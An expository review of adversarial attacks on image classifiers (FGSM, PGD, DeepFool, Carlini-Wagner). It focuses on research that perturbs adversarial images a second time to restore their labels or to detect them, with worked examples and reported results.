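# Adversarial attacks on adversarial examples, and what they show about image classifiers

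## What it means to perturb an adversarial image again

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. People usually don't notice the change. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a typical pair of bagel pictures that look identical to a human, one of which a neural network labels a piano. The review traces the discovery to Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. Researchers have since devised many methods for making such images and for defending classifiers against them.

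Most research on adversarial attacks starts from natural images, but a smaller body of work perturbs images that are already adversarial. The classifier might keep the wrong label or change it, perhaps to the right one. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a stop sign with an adversarial perturbation on it. Detecting the tampering is not enough, because the car still has to stop. It can't simply stop at every suspicious sign, since another may be an altered speed limit sign. If a second perturbation could recover the original label, the car could respond correctly. This also matters scientifically, because how the classifier labels an adversarial image after a second perturbation is evidence about where the image lies among the classifier's categories, and so about why it fools the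 classifier.

### Classifiers, distances and boundaries

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. A colour image in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour intensities each, which makes a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits. A final function, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, and the image gets the label with the highest score. People often read the softmax outputs as probabilities, though Li and colleagues caution that very often they are not.

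*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual ways to measure the size of a perturbation, two of which matter here. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, found by squaring the change to each number, adding the squares and taking the square root. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can give different impressions of the same perturbation. An L-infinity size of 8/255, a common limit in experiments, means that no intensity changes by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. But if all 3,072 intensities in a 32×32 RGB image change by that much, the L2 size is about 1.74. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

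The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie and the top label changes from one class to another. The margin of an image is its distance, in a stated norm, to the nearest point on that boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an image as this distance, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The exact margin is generally infeasible to compute for a deep network, but a successful attack gives an upper bound, because the nearest boundary can be no farther away than the perturbed image.

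An adversarial example is an image x′ = x + δ, where δ is small in the chosen norm and the classifier labels x′ differently from x. It makes sense to start only with images that the classifier labels correctly, since otherwise the attack has no correct label to remove.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that spend a budget

An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding δ. A minimal-perturbation attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the change to a budget ε and makes the classifier's loss as large as it can within that limit. The loss is the measure of error that training is designed to reduce, and it is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. The type of attack determines how far past the boundary the image ends up, and everything that follows about second perturbations depends on that distance.

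The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is the simplest fixed-budget attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Then it moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, all at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

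With a single crude step of size ε = 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a convolutional network's error rate on CIFAR-10 images to 87.15%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point within the budget, take a small sign-of-the-gradient step, bring the result back inside the budget if it has left, and repeat. (Without the random start, this is the basic iterative method, or BIM.) In their hardest CIFAR-10 test, they took 20 steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst that any gradient-based attack can do within the budget. PGD's objective doesn't reward stopping when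 the label flips, so the attack keeps changing the image if the loss can still rise.

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At each step it treats the classifier as linear near the current image, works out which class boundary would then be closest, and moves the image straight to it. Real boundaries curve, so it repeats this until the label changes. The procedure tends to converge on the boundary, where two classes tie, so it finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to carry the image just across. The researchers don't guarantee that the result is the true minimum, but they report perturbations about a fifth the size of those FGSM needed.

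The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) also minimises the perturbation, by a slower and more thorough search. It looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where the first term penalises distance and f measures how far the attack is from success. The authors tried seven versions of f and settled on one that compares logits: the highest logit among the other classes, minus the logit of the class that the attacker has chosen. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still yields a misclassified image. A further parameter, κ, asks for more than bare success. With κ = 0, the authors' own setting, the attack has no reason to go on once the chosen class draws level. With a larger κ it looks for an image in which that class leads by κ, and so for one deeper inside the wrong region.

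Rounding the pixel values of an adversarial image is a very slight second perturbation, and the 2016 paper reports that its effect depends on the attack. The paper's attack treats pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the resulting images have to be rounded. Rounding rarely affects whether FGSM with ε = 0.1 succeeds. The paper's own attack makes much smaller perturbations, so rounding could not be ignored. The method therefore includes a search over neighbouring pixel values to restore the attack where rounding has weakened it.

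Attacks are harder to sort in practice than on paper, because how far an image ends up from the boundary depends heavily on when the attack stops. Li and colleagues describe PGD as running for a set number of steps or until the label changes. A version that stops at the first success will leave its images much nearer the boundary than one that runs to the end. In *Properties of adv−1*, a 2018 conference paper, Worzyk and Kramer raised the FGSM budget gradually until the label changed, which turned a fixed-budget attack into a minimal-perturbation one. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* that attacks that send a model many queries tend to stop at the first success to save queries.

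"C&W" refers to different attacks in different papers. In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) use it for the minimal-perturbation attack just described, whose search ends just past the boundary. Mądry and colleagues use "CW" only for the loss function, which they optimize with PGD at a fixed budget. Wu and colleagues also limit every attack they test, including "C&W", to 8/255, and they group it with PGD among the attacks that best withstand random noise. Two papers can therefore both be right when one reports that C&W images are unusually easy to move out of the wrong class and the other reports that they are unusually hard to move.

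### What the attacker aims at and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the image any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives it the wrong label that the attacker chose. For example, if the attacker wants a bagel to be labeled a piano, the label "doughnut" counts as a failure. Targeted attacks are harder, and Morimoto and colleagues note that they need larger perturbations when the classifier initially gave the chosen class little confidence.

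In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W all assume this. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's output. Score-based attacks use the model's scores, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial image made for one model to fool another.

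### The second attack

A second attack is an adversarial attack on an image that is already adversarial, and the image it produces is a second-order adversarial example. The terminology is not settled. Rottmann and colleagues call the attack a counter attack, Morimoto and colleagues call it a re-attack, and Worzyk and Kramer call the resulting images adv⁻¹, by analogy with an inverse. Random noise can also serve as a second perturbation, but it is not an attack because nobody chose its direction.

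The defender usually runs the second attack, and can use white-box methods freely because they own the model. But the defender lacks the correct label, which the first attacker had. The first attacker knew that the image showed a bagel, and so could push it away from "bagel". The defender sees only "piano", and can push the image away from that label without knowing what the correct one is. The defender also doesn't usually know whether a given image is adversarial. Wu and colleagues therefore perturb every incoming image. Morimoto and colleagues leave detection to a separate program, assume that every image they receive is adversarial, and keep perturbing it until the label changes.

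Perturbing an adversarial image again can have four outcomes. The second attack may recover the original label, which Morimoto and colleagues call rectification. It may produce a third label, neither the true one nor the one from the first attack, and so disturb the first attack without repairing it. The wrong label may simply stay. Or it may stay and become more secure, because the image has moved deeper into the wrong region and has a larger margin there. The label is the same in the last two outcomes, so telling them apart requires measuring the margin, or at least the wrong label's lead in the logits.

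Some defenders focus less on the label an image gets after a second attack than on how hard it is to change the label. Worzyk and Kramer recorded both the label each second attack reached and the L2 distance it covered, and other groups have counted the steps. If adversarial images change label after a shorter distance or fewer steps than natural images do, these measurements can be used to detect them.

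"Second-order" has two other meanings in related work, and neither applies here. In optimisation, it refers to second derivatives. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses "second-order attack" in this sense, for an attack on natural images that takes account of the loss surface's curvature, which is contained in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The paper uses the attack to speed up adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial images with their correct labels. In language processing, attacks on text classifiers often use a second model to check that an altered sentence still means the same as the original. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) uses the term for sentences that fool this checking model, for instance by swapping words for their antonyms while keeping the similarity score high.

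### A worked example with a straight boundary

A linear classifier with two classes can score an image x as w·x + b, assigning class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. If an image has a score of 3 and the weight vector w has an L2 norm of 2, moving the image a distance d directly against w lowers its score by 2d. The score is zero at the boundary, so the image's distance from the boundary, called its margin, is 1.5. This calculation is exact for a linear classifier, and DeepFool repeats it at every step.

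A minimal attack moves the image 1.5 to the boundary, and DeepFool's extra 2% moves it another 0.03 beyond. The score is now −0.06 and the label is B. A second attack only has to move the image 0.03, a fiftieth of the original distance, to return the label to A. Rottmann and colleagues likewise expect the second perturbation of a C&W image in a real network to be far smaller than the first.

A fixed-budget attack with an L2 budget of 4 on the same image uses the whole budget, because every further step raises the loss. It ends 2.5 past the boundary, with a score of −5. A second attack must move the image at least 2.5 to restore the label A, which is more than the 1.5 the natural image had to move to lose it. By this measure the adversarial image is more robust than the natural one, and a detector that looked for unusually short perturbations would classify it as natural. The C&W attack can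 reach the same point if the score is the difference between two logits, because setting κ = 5 requires exactly this lead.

Random noise behaves differently from either attack. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 3,072 coordinates. The total length of this noise is about 5.5 (0.1 times the square root of 3,072), longer than any perturbation in the example so far, but only its component along w can change the score. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction. Here the component along w has a standard deviation of only 0.1, regardless of the number of dimensions, and nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to w.

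The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the direction of the boundary. It carries the image that sits 0.03 past the boundary back to label A about 38% of the time. In about 12% of draws, the image moves towards the boundary without reaching it, and in the remaining half it moves deeper into B, the wrong label. The noise practically never changes the label of the natural image, whose margin of 1.5 is 15 standard deviations, or of the fixed-budget image, whose margin is 2.5. Noise can therefore separate the minimally perturbed image from the natural one very well, but cannot separate the fixed-budget image from the natural one at all.

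The contrast between noise and attack is greater in the L-infinity norm. If all 3,072 weights are equal in size, an attack that shifts every coordinate in its harmful direction reaches the boundary when each has moved by about 0.027, or 7 of the 255 steps in an image file. The noise moves a typical coordinate several times as far without reaching the boundary, because its signs do not consistently match those of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues base their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect, in which many tiny changes that push the score in the same direction add up to a large change.

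The two-class example makes a second attack seem more likely to return an image to its original class than it really is. With two classes, any image that leaves B must go back to A. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the larger ImageNet collection has a thousand, so an image pushed out of the wrong class can land in another wrong one. Real boundaries also curve, so the shortest way out of the wrong region may not be the way the image came in.

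Researchers disagree about which part of this example real adversarial images resemble. Some think such images are fragile by nature. They reason that an image an attack has just pushed across a boundary should lie closer to it than natural images do, so a small change should send it back. Others, supported by Wu and colleagues' comparison of attacks, attribute the fragility to attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, and expect images to keep their new label if the attack continues past that point. A third view starts from the observation, stressed by Goodfellow and colleagues, that the same adversarial image often fools models of different designs. On this view, the perturbation is a pattern that many models share, and how firmly it holds the new label in place depends on more than the distance to any one model's boundary.

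## The view that adversarial images are fragile by nature

The best argument that adversarial images are fragile by nature is that they reach their positions in a different way from natural images. Training repeatedly lowers a classifier's loss on natural images, which tends to leave them some distance from any decision boundary. An attacker usually wants to keep the perturbation small, reach a particular label or save queries, and rarely tries to make the image secure in its new class. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, argue that these aims tend to conflict with a wide margin, so most adversarial images end up only just across the boundary. A second attack should then have less distance to cover than it would from a natural image, and a defender can measure the difference.

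### Attacking adversarial images on purpose

Worzyk and Kramer tested this in 2018. Pedro Tabacof and Eduardo Valle had already added random noise to adversarial images to see how many kept their labels, and Worzyk and Kramer used attacks instead of noise. They made adversarial images from MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five attacks: FGSM, BIM, C&W, the virtual adversarial method and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a small number of influential pixels. They left out JSMA on ImageNet because it needed too much computation. They then ran every attack again, with the same settings, on every adversarial image.

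On MNIST, C&W, FGSM and JSMA moved adversarial images a shorter L2 distance on average than they moved natural ones, except when BIM had made the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, FGSM moved the images from all five first attacks a shorter distance than natural images, and C&W and JSMA did so for four of the five. On ImageNet, C&W and FGSM did so for three of the four first attacks, and the exception was again BIM.

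Worzyk and Kramer concluded that a threshold on the distance should detect adversarial images, because the 99% confidence intervals of the average distances did not overlap. But with 1,000 images in each group and equal spread, the intervals can be separate even when the averages differ by only about a sixth of a standard deviation. A threshold would then sort individual images little better than chance.

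The resulting labels varied even more with the first attack. When FGSM attacked C&W images, the original label returned for 99.6% of them on MNIST, 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet. For BIM images, the averages over all second attacks were 15.5%, 0.26% and 0.91%. Worzyk and Kramer found it notable that C&W images reverted so often, since C&W makes the smallest perturbations of the attacks they used. One would expect this if a small perturbation means a position close to the boundary. The second attack also mattered. JSMA restored only 10.8% of the MNIST labels, about the one in nine expected from picking another digit at random.

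The same researchers turned the idea into a detector that attacks each input and uses a trained classifier to predict, from the size of the change, whether the input was already adversarial. *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition* (Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer, 2020) applied the method to recordings of ten spoken words and reported up to 99.85% accuracy. The study randomly split its attacked samples into training and test sets, so versions of the same recording may have been in both, which would make the task easier.

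### Why a Carlini-Wagner image ends on the boundary

Worzyk and Kramer had measured a tendency. Rottmann and colleagues proved that for one attack, under certain assumptions, the separation becomes perfect as the first attack runs longer. They write the L2 version of C&W as a penalised minimisation, in which the attack looks for the image x that minimises

F(x) = ‖x − x₀‖² + a · f(x)

f(x) = max{Z_t(x) − max_{i≠t} Z_i(x), 0}

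Here x₀ is the natural image, t is its label and Z_i is the logit of class i. The penalty f is positive when the classifier still gives the original label and zero otherwise, and the constant a sets its weight.

In the straight-boundary example from the previous section, the natural image had a score of 3, and each unit of distance lowered the score by 2. At distance d, the objective is therefore d² + a(3 − 2d) up to the boundary at 1.5, and d² beyond it. If a = 5, the slope before the boundary is 2d − 10, which is negative, so the attack moves outwards. Past the boundary the penalty is gone and the slope is 2d, so the attack moves back and can settle only at 1.5. If a = 1, the penalty is too light, and the attack fails because it settles at a distance of 1, still inside the original class.

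A real network has curved boundaries, but Rottmann and colleagues consider networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of images into finitely many flat-sided regions, called polytopes. Within each polytope, every logit is a linear function of the image plus a constant. The gradient of the penalty is therefore constant inside a polytope and can change only at its edges.

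The attack moves down the objective in steps that shrink over time, but slowly enough that their total length has no limit. An existing theorem about such methods implies that the attack converges to a stationary point, where the gradient, generalised to allow for the jumps, can equal zero.

If the attack succeeds, the stationary point it reaches must lie on the boundary. Strictly past the boundary, the loss is just the squared distance from x₀, which a small step towards x₀ always reduces, so no stationary point can lie there. A stationary point inside the original class would mean that the attack had failed. Rottmann and colleagues don't guarantee that the attack finds the nearest part of the boundary, but their argument doesn't require this, because an image close to any part of the boundary has a small margin.

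### Why a second attack stays close

Suppose the first attack stops at an image x_k, which has the wrong label and lies within a distance ε of the stationary point x\*. The second attack starts from x_k and minimises the same kind of objective, but this one measures distance from x_k and penalises the wrong label with weight b. The attack stops as soon as the label changes. Rottmann and colleagues prove that it stays within 3ε of x\*.

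The proof considers what happens if the second attack reaches a point x that is between 2ε and 3ε from x\* and still has the wrong label. The distance term pulls x towards x_k. Since x_k is within ε of x\*, the two lie in roughly the same direction from x, and the cosine of the angle between those directions is at least 1/6. The penalty is positive at x, zero at x\* and linear on the polytope that contains both, so it falls along the line from x to x\* and also pulls x towards x\*. A sufficiently small step therefore brings the image closer to x\*. A small step also can't cross the whole shell between 2ε and 3ε, so the image stays within 3ε of x\*.

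This argument needs several assumptions:

- The first attack has succeeded and run long enough for the ball of radius 3ε around x\* to lie entirely within the polytopes that meet at x\*. Otherwise the penalty might not fall along the line to x\*.
- The penalty has no zero gradients inside the polytopes, since the second attack would have no direction to follow there, and no polytope edge runs along a decision boundary.
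- The second attack starts with a small enough step and gives its penalty enough weight to make it cross the boundary.

Rottmann and colleagues think the conditions on gradients and polytope edges should almost always hold for networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The defender chooses the step size and the weight, while the attacker chooses how long the first attack runs.

The second attack starts within ε of x\* and stays within 3ε of it, so its start and end points are at most 4ε apart. By choosing ε tightly, Rottmann and colleagues bound this distance by eight times the gap between x_k and x\*. That gap shrinks towards zero as the first attack continues, while the distances from natural images to a boundary stay the same. With enough iterations, almost every adversarial image therefore needs a shorter second perturbation than almost every natural one. The result holds for both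 targeted and untargeted first attacks.

### How well the distance separates images in practice

The usual measure of a test like this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A defender picks a threshold and flags every image whose second perturbation is shorter than it. A higher threshold catches more adversarial images but also flags more natural ones. The curve plots the share of adversarial images flagged against the share of natural images flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image needs a shorter second perturbation than a randomly chosen natural one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

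Rottmann and colleagues first tested a network with eight hidden neurons that separates two crescents of points on a plane, a problem small enough for them to check their assumptions directly. Whenever the first attack ended within ε of the stationary point, the second ended within 3ε, even in cases that broke the condition on polytopes. Separation improved as they gave the first attack more iterations, and was perfect by 2,048. They saw similar behaviour on CIFAR-10, where they could not check the assumptions.

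They then ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for 1,000 iterations with default settings, and let the two use different norms. The L0 norm here is the number of values changed. Each entry is an AUROC.

| Dataset | Norm of second attack | First attack L0 | First attack L2 | First attack L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 91.86% | 99.62% | 99.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 91.25% | 99.13% | 99.17% |
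| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 89.23% | 96.81% | 96.29% |
| ImageNet | L0 | 98.73% | 99.30% | 99.73% |
| ImageNet | L2 | 95.82% | 96.04% | 96.75% |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 96.31% | 94.55% | 95.61% |

The defender evidently doesn't need to know which norm the attacker used. The proof covers only L2, so the high figures for the other norms are experimental. The best of them, 99.73%, comes from a pairing that doesn't involve L2. Rottmann and colleagues still favour L2 for the second attack because it needs the least computation.

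Despite these figures, most of the detector's alarms would be false if adversarial images were rare. On CIFAR-10, with L2 for both attacks and the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, the detector missed 197 of 5,000 adversarial images and wrongly flagged 191 of 5,000 natural ones. At those rates, if only one incoming image in a hundred were adversarial, about four out of five alarms would be false.

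Still, the more thoroughly C&W minimises the perturbation, the easier it is for a second attack to detect, even though attackers usually want a small perturbation because it is harder for a person to see.

### The cost of a second attack as a test

To find a general test for adversarial images, Zhao and colleagues first used CLEVER, a method that samples gradients around an image to estimate the smallest perturbation that would change its label. On 100 MNIST images, the average estimate was 3.56 for natural images, 0.11 for FGSM images, 0.03 for BIM images and 0.0004 for C&W images. On CIFAR-10, C&W images again scored far lower than natural ones (0.0005 against 0.385), but FGSM images scored 0.274, and the confidence intervals for FGSM and natural images overlapped.

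BIM images look fragile here, although Worzyk and Kramer found them hard to separate from natural ones. These results don't necessarily conflict, because how far BIM moves an image past the decision boundary depends on its settings and on when it stops. Zhao and colleagues chose one of two available BIM implementations.

CLEVER took about 450 seconds per MNIST image and 1,150 per CIFAR-10 image, too slow for a working detector. Zhao and colleagues therefore attacked each image and counted the iterations until its label changed, reasoning that an image with a small margin should need fewer. FGSM could not serve as this second attack because it takes only one step. C&W gave unstable counts because it keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after it succeeds. BIM worked well. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 14 queries to the classifier for an adversarial image and 65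 for a natural one.

They built two kinds of detector from these counts. One uses only the counts for 1,000 natural images and flags any new image whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below their average, a threshold that wrongly flags about 10% of natural images. The other compares a new image's count with those of 1,000 natural and 1,000 adversarial images and classifies the image by the majority label among the 100 closest. When Zhao and colleagues combined four second attacks in this nearest-neighbour detector, its average accuracy was 99.36% on MNIST, 92.31% on CIFAR-10 and 94.48% on ImageNet.

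The averages hide large differences between first attacks. With BIM as the second attack on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 99.8% for C&W images, 95.5% for JSMA, 86.4% for BIM and 71.2% for FGSM. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the classifier, which labelled only 80.3% of test images correctly, so many natural images were easy to attack too. On a classifier with 90.5% accuracy, the AUROC rose to 89.9% for FGSM and fell to 91.8% for C&W, though the C&W settings had also changed. The wide margin of natural images therefore depends partly on the classifier, and the test works less well when the classifier is inaccurate.

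An attacker who knows about the test can try to give adversarial images a wider margin. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by raising κ, the minimum lead the wrong class must have in a C&W attack. On MNIST, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the average L2 perturbation by about half, from 1.71 to 2.53, and increased the iterations needed for a second attack from about 1 to 43.

Zhao and colleagues responded by adding defences that work best against large perturbations. On MNIST they used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce natural images, and flagged any image it reproduced badly. The autoencoder missed about 21% of attacks at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20. The iteration count caught every attack up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20, so no attack got past both.

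On CIFAR-10 they combined the detector with an adversarially trained classifier and capped the L2 perturbation at 1.6. C&W with κ = 0 succeeded 72% of the time against this classifier alone and 0% of the time once they added the detector. This is their best-known result, but an attack with κ = 0 doesn't take the detector into account. Attacks with a higher κ are a more relevant test. At most 3% of these succeeded, because adversarial training made it hard to reach the larger lead this requires within the cap. These are the defenders' own tests, and informed attackers have defeated many earlier detectors.

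### Fragility under changes that are not attacks

If adversarial images are fragile by nature, they should also change label under disturbances not aimed at a decision boundary. Zuo and Zeng (2021), in *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, erased randomly chosen pixels and filled the gaps by inpainting, which estimates missing pixels from their surroundings. On 1,000 natural CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, erasing about 5% to 15% of the pixels reduced accuracy to between 24.2% and 35.9%, and inpainting brought it back up to between 90.5% and 96.6%. For C&W adversarial images made from the same 1,000 images, erasing and inpainting reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%.

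Their detector repeats the procedure with 11 random selections of pixels and passes the classifier's outputs to a second, trained classifier. On ImageNet it caught up to 99.3% of C&W images and 95.0% of DeepFool images, while wrongly flagging 2.7% of natural ones. In another test, an attacker who knew about the detector and restarted C&W up to 150 times per image got past it on 21 of 500 images, or 4.2%. The researchers kept κ at 0 in that test, reasoning that a larger κ would only make the attacker's task harder, but Zhao and colleagues had raised κ because it makes the classification of adversarial images harder to change.

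Erase-and-restore may not measure the margin. Zuo and Zeng's explanation is that the perturbed pixels work together, so erasing some of them breaks up their combined effect, and inpainting fills the gaps with values that suit a natural image rather than the attack. On this account, the procedure partly removes the first perturbation instead of adding an independent one. Natural images have no such perturbation to remove, so their labels could change less often even if their margins were no wider.

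Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, left the pixels missing. They slid a small dark square across each image and recorded the classifier's output at every position. Their measure, sliding-mask confidence entropy, is

H = (1/n) Σᵢ (−Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ)

where n is the number of positions and pᵢⱼ is the softmax output for class j with the square at position i. The inner sum is the entropy of the output, which is zero when one class gets everything and largest when all classes get the same. With ten classes the maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.32. An output split 99% to 1% between two classes has an entropy of about 0.08, and an even split between two has an entropy of 1. The default rule flags an image as adversarial if H is above 0.1, so it tolerates very little doubt.

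The measure doesn't subtract the entropy of the uncovered image, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the square. An image very close to a boundary has nearly equal outputs for two classes even when uncovered, and will score high for that reason alone. High scores therefore fit the idea that adversarial images lie close to a boundary, but they are weaker evidence that covering part of an image affects adversarial images more than other images.

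Li and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, so guessing would be right half the time. Using a classifier with 96% accuracy and a 3-by-3-pixel square, they correctly identified 96.5% of images when the attack was JSMA, 91.5% for DeepFool, 84% for FGSM, 71% for PGD and 60.5% for BIM. With a 7-by-7 square, detection accuracy rose to 76% for PGD and 62.5% for BIM. These results are favourable because the researchers tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result. With a weaker classifier, a ResNet-50 with 79.1% accuracy, detection accuracy for BIM fell to 51.5%.

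The natural and adversarial entropies overlapped most for BIM, PGD and two related attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that some adversarial images have lost essential features of the original class and gained features of the new one, which would make their wrong labels more stable.

The proof by Rottmann and colleagues gives no reason to expect fragile images from attacks that raise the loss within a fixed budget. In the proof, a C&W image ends up on the boundary because only the distance term remains once the label has changed, and that term pulls the image back towards the original. Fixed-budget attacks have no such term and can leave the image well inside the wrong class. Rottmann and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning may not extend to attacks that don't minimise the perturbation. Even for C&W, they assume κ = 0, and a larger κ would make the attack settle past the boundary.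 They left that case to future work, though they expected that C&W's efficiency would still make it detectable.

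## The view that fragility belongs to the attack and not to the image

The opposing view is that an adversarial image's fragility depends on how the attack was run. On this view, a test for short second perturbations detects only attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, and an attacker can evade it by running the attack for longer.

### Nine attacks under the same noise

The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who ran nine attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks and then added random noise to the attacked images. The attacks and the noise were each limited to an L-infinity norm of 8/255. One network, which had ordinary training and no defence, labelled 94.78% of natural test images correctly, and 91.32% after noise was added. The table shows its accuracy on the attacked images.

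| Attack | When it stops | Accuracy before noise | Accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | After a set number of steps | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| APGD-CE (PGD with an adaptive step size) | After a set number of steps | 0.00% | 1.16% |
| APGD-T (the same, aimed at each wrong class in turn) | After a set number of steps | 0.00% | 1.16% |
| AutoAttack (four attacks combined) | Varies | 0.00% | 1.20% |
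| C&W loss at a fixed budget | After a set number of steps | 0.00% | 15.97% |
| Square | At the first success | 0.39% | 56.41% |
| DeepFool | Just past the boundary | 0.83% | 74.57% |
| RayS | At the first success | 0.04% | 79.15% |
| FAB | At the smallest perturbation it can find | 0.04% | 84.37% |

FAB refines DeepFool's search for the nearest decision boundary. Adding noise restored the correct label to about 89% of the images that FAB had made the classifier mislabel, but to none of PGD's.

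Square, which uses the network's scores, and RayS, which uses only its labels, are black-box attacks that may need 1,000 to 40,000 queries per image. Attacking the 10,000 test images could take 20 to 30 hours on a graphics processor that ran PGD in a few seconds. Stopping at the first success saves some of that time, but the resulting image is then only one step from an image that the network still labelled correctly. Wu and colleagues add that images far from the boundary may also be hard to find without gradients.

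The stopping rule explains only part of the table, because the loss that an attack maximises also affects how well its images withstand noise. PGD and the C&W loss had the same budget, yet noise restored about 16% of the test images in one case and none in the other. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect on TRADES, an adversarially trained network. The C&W loss fooled it more often than PGD did before noise was added, but less often afterwards.

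Noise also restored the original class of more FAB images than closeness to a boundary can explain. As in the straight-boundary example, symmetric noise should restore at most half of the images just past a flat boundary. The noise restored FAB images nearly nine times in ten. The wrong class must therefore fill much less than half of the space around them at the scale of the noise, as a thin wedge or a small pocket would.

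Adversarially trained networks mostly showed the same order with smaller differences. On TRADES, noise raised accuracy by 15.8 percentage points against FAB, 11.6 against RayS and 0.2 against PGD, though a deliberate second attack called Hedge Defense raised it more against all three. A network with the most basic form of adversarial training was an exception, because noise raised its accuracy by 22 points against RayS but by almost nothing against FAB. FAB had fooled that network much less often than PGD had.

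### What a printer and a camera undo

Outside a computer, images undergo changes that nobody designed as a defence. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to an ImageNet classifier. They did nothing to help the images survive. To measure the damage they defined the destruction rate:

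d = Σₖ C(xₖ) · (1 − C(x′ₖ)) · C(T(x′ₖ)) / Σₖ C(xₖ) · (1 − C(x′ₖ))

Here xₖ is a natural image, x′ₖ is its adversarial version and T is the transformation, in this case printing and photographing. C is 1 if the classifier labels an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator counts the images whose label the attack changed from right to wrong, and the numerator counts how many of those the transformation made right again. The numerator leaves out images that the transformation moves to a different wrong label, so the destruction rate measures rectification and not whether the attacker's label stays in place.

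Kurakin and colleagues compared the single-step FGSM with two iterative attacks, BIM and one that targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. For each attack and budget, they used 102 randomly chosen images and another 102 selected to favour the attacker. The classifier had labelled the natural versions of the selected images correctly and mislabelled the adversarial versions with at least 80% confidence. The table shows destruction rates.

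| Attack | 2/255, random images | 2/255, selected images | 16/255, random images | 16/255, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 49.5% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 71.7% | 80.8% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 82.1% | 93.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Larger perturbations survived being photographed better, and those from the single-step attack, FGSM, survived best. The researchers attribute this to iterative attacks finding subtler patterns, which depend on the exact values of many pixels together and are blurred by a photograph. FGSM shifts every pixel value by the full amount allowed, which produces a coarser pattern. The results for images selected for high confidence support this explanation. Those images should have survived better than random ones, and with FGSM they did, but with iterative attacks they survived worse.

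This is a problem for a simple version of the view, which holds that an attack that keeps going produces a less fragile image. PGD is also iterative, and noise had no effect on its images in Wu and colleagues' test. The settings may explain part of the difference. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by only 1/255 per step and took just enough steps to reach the limit of the budget, while Wu and colleagues took 20 steps of 4/255 within a budget of 8/255.

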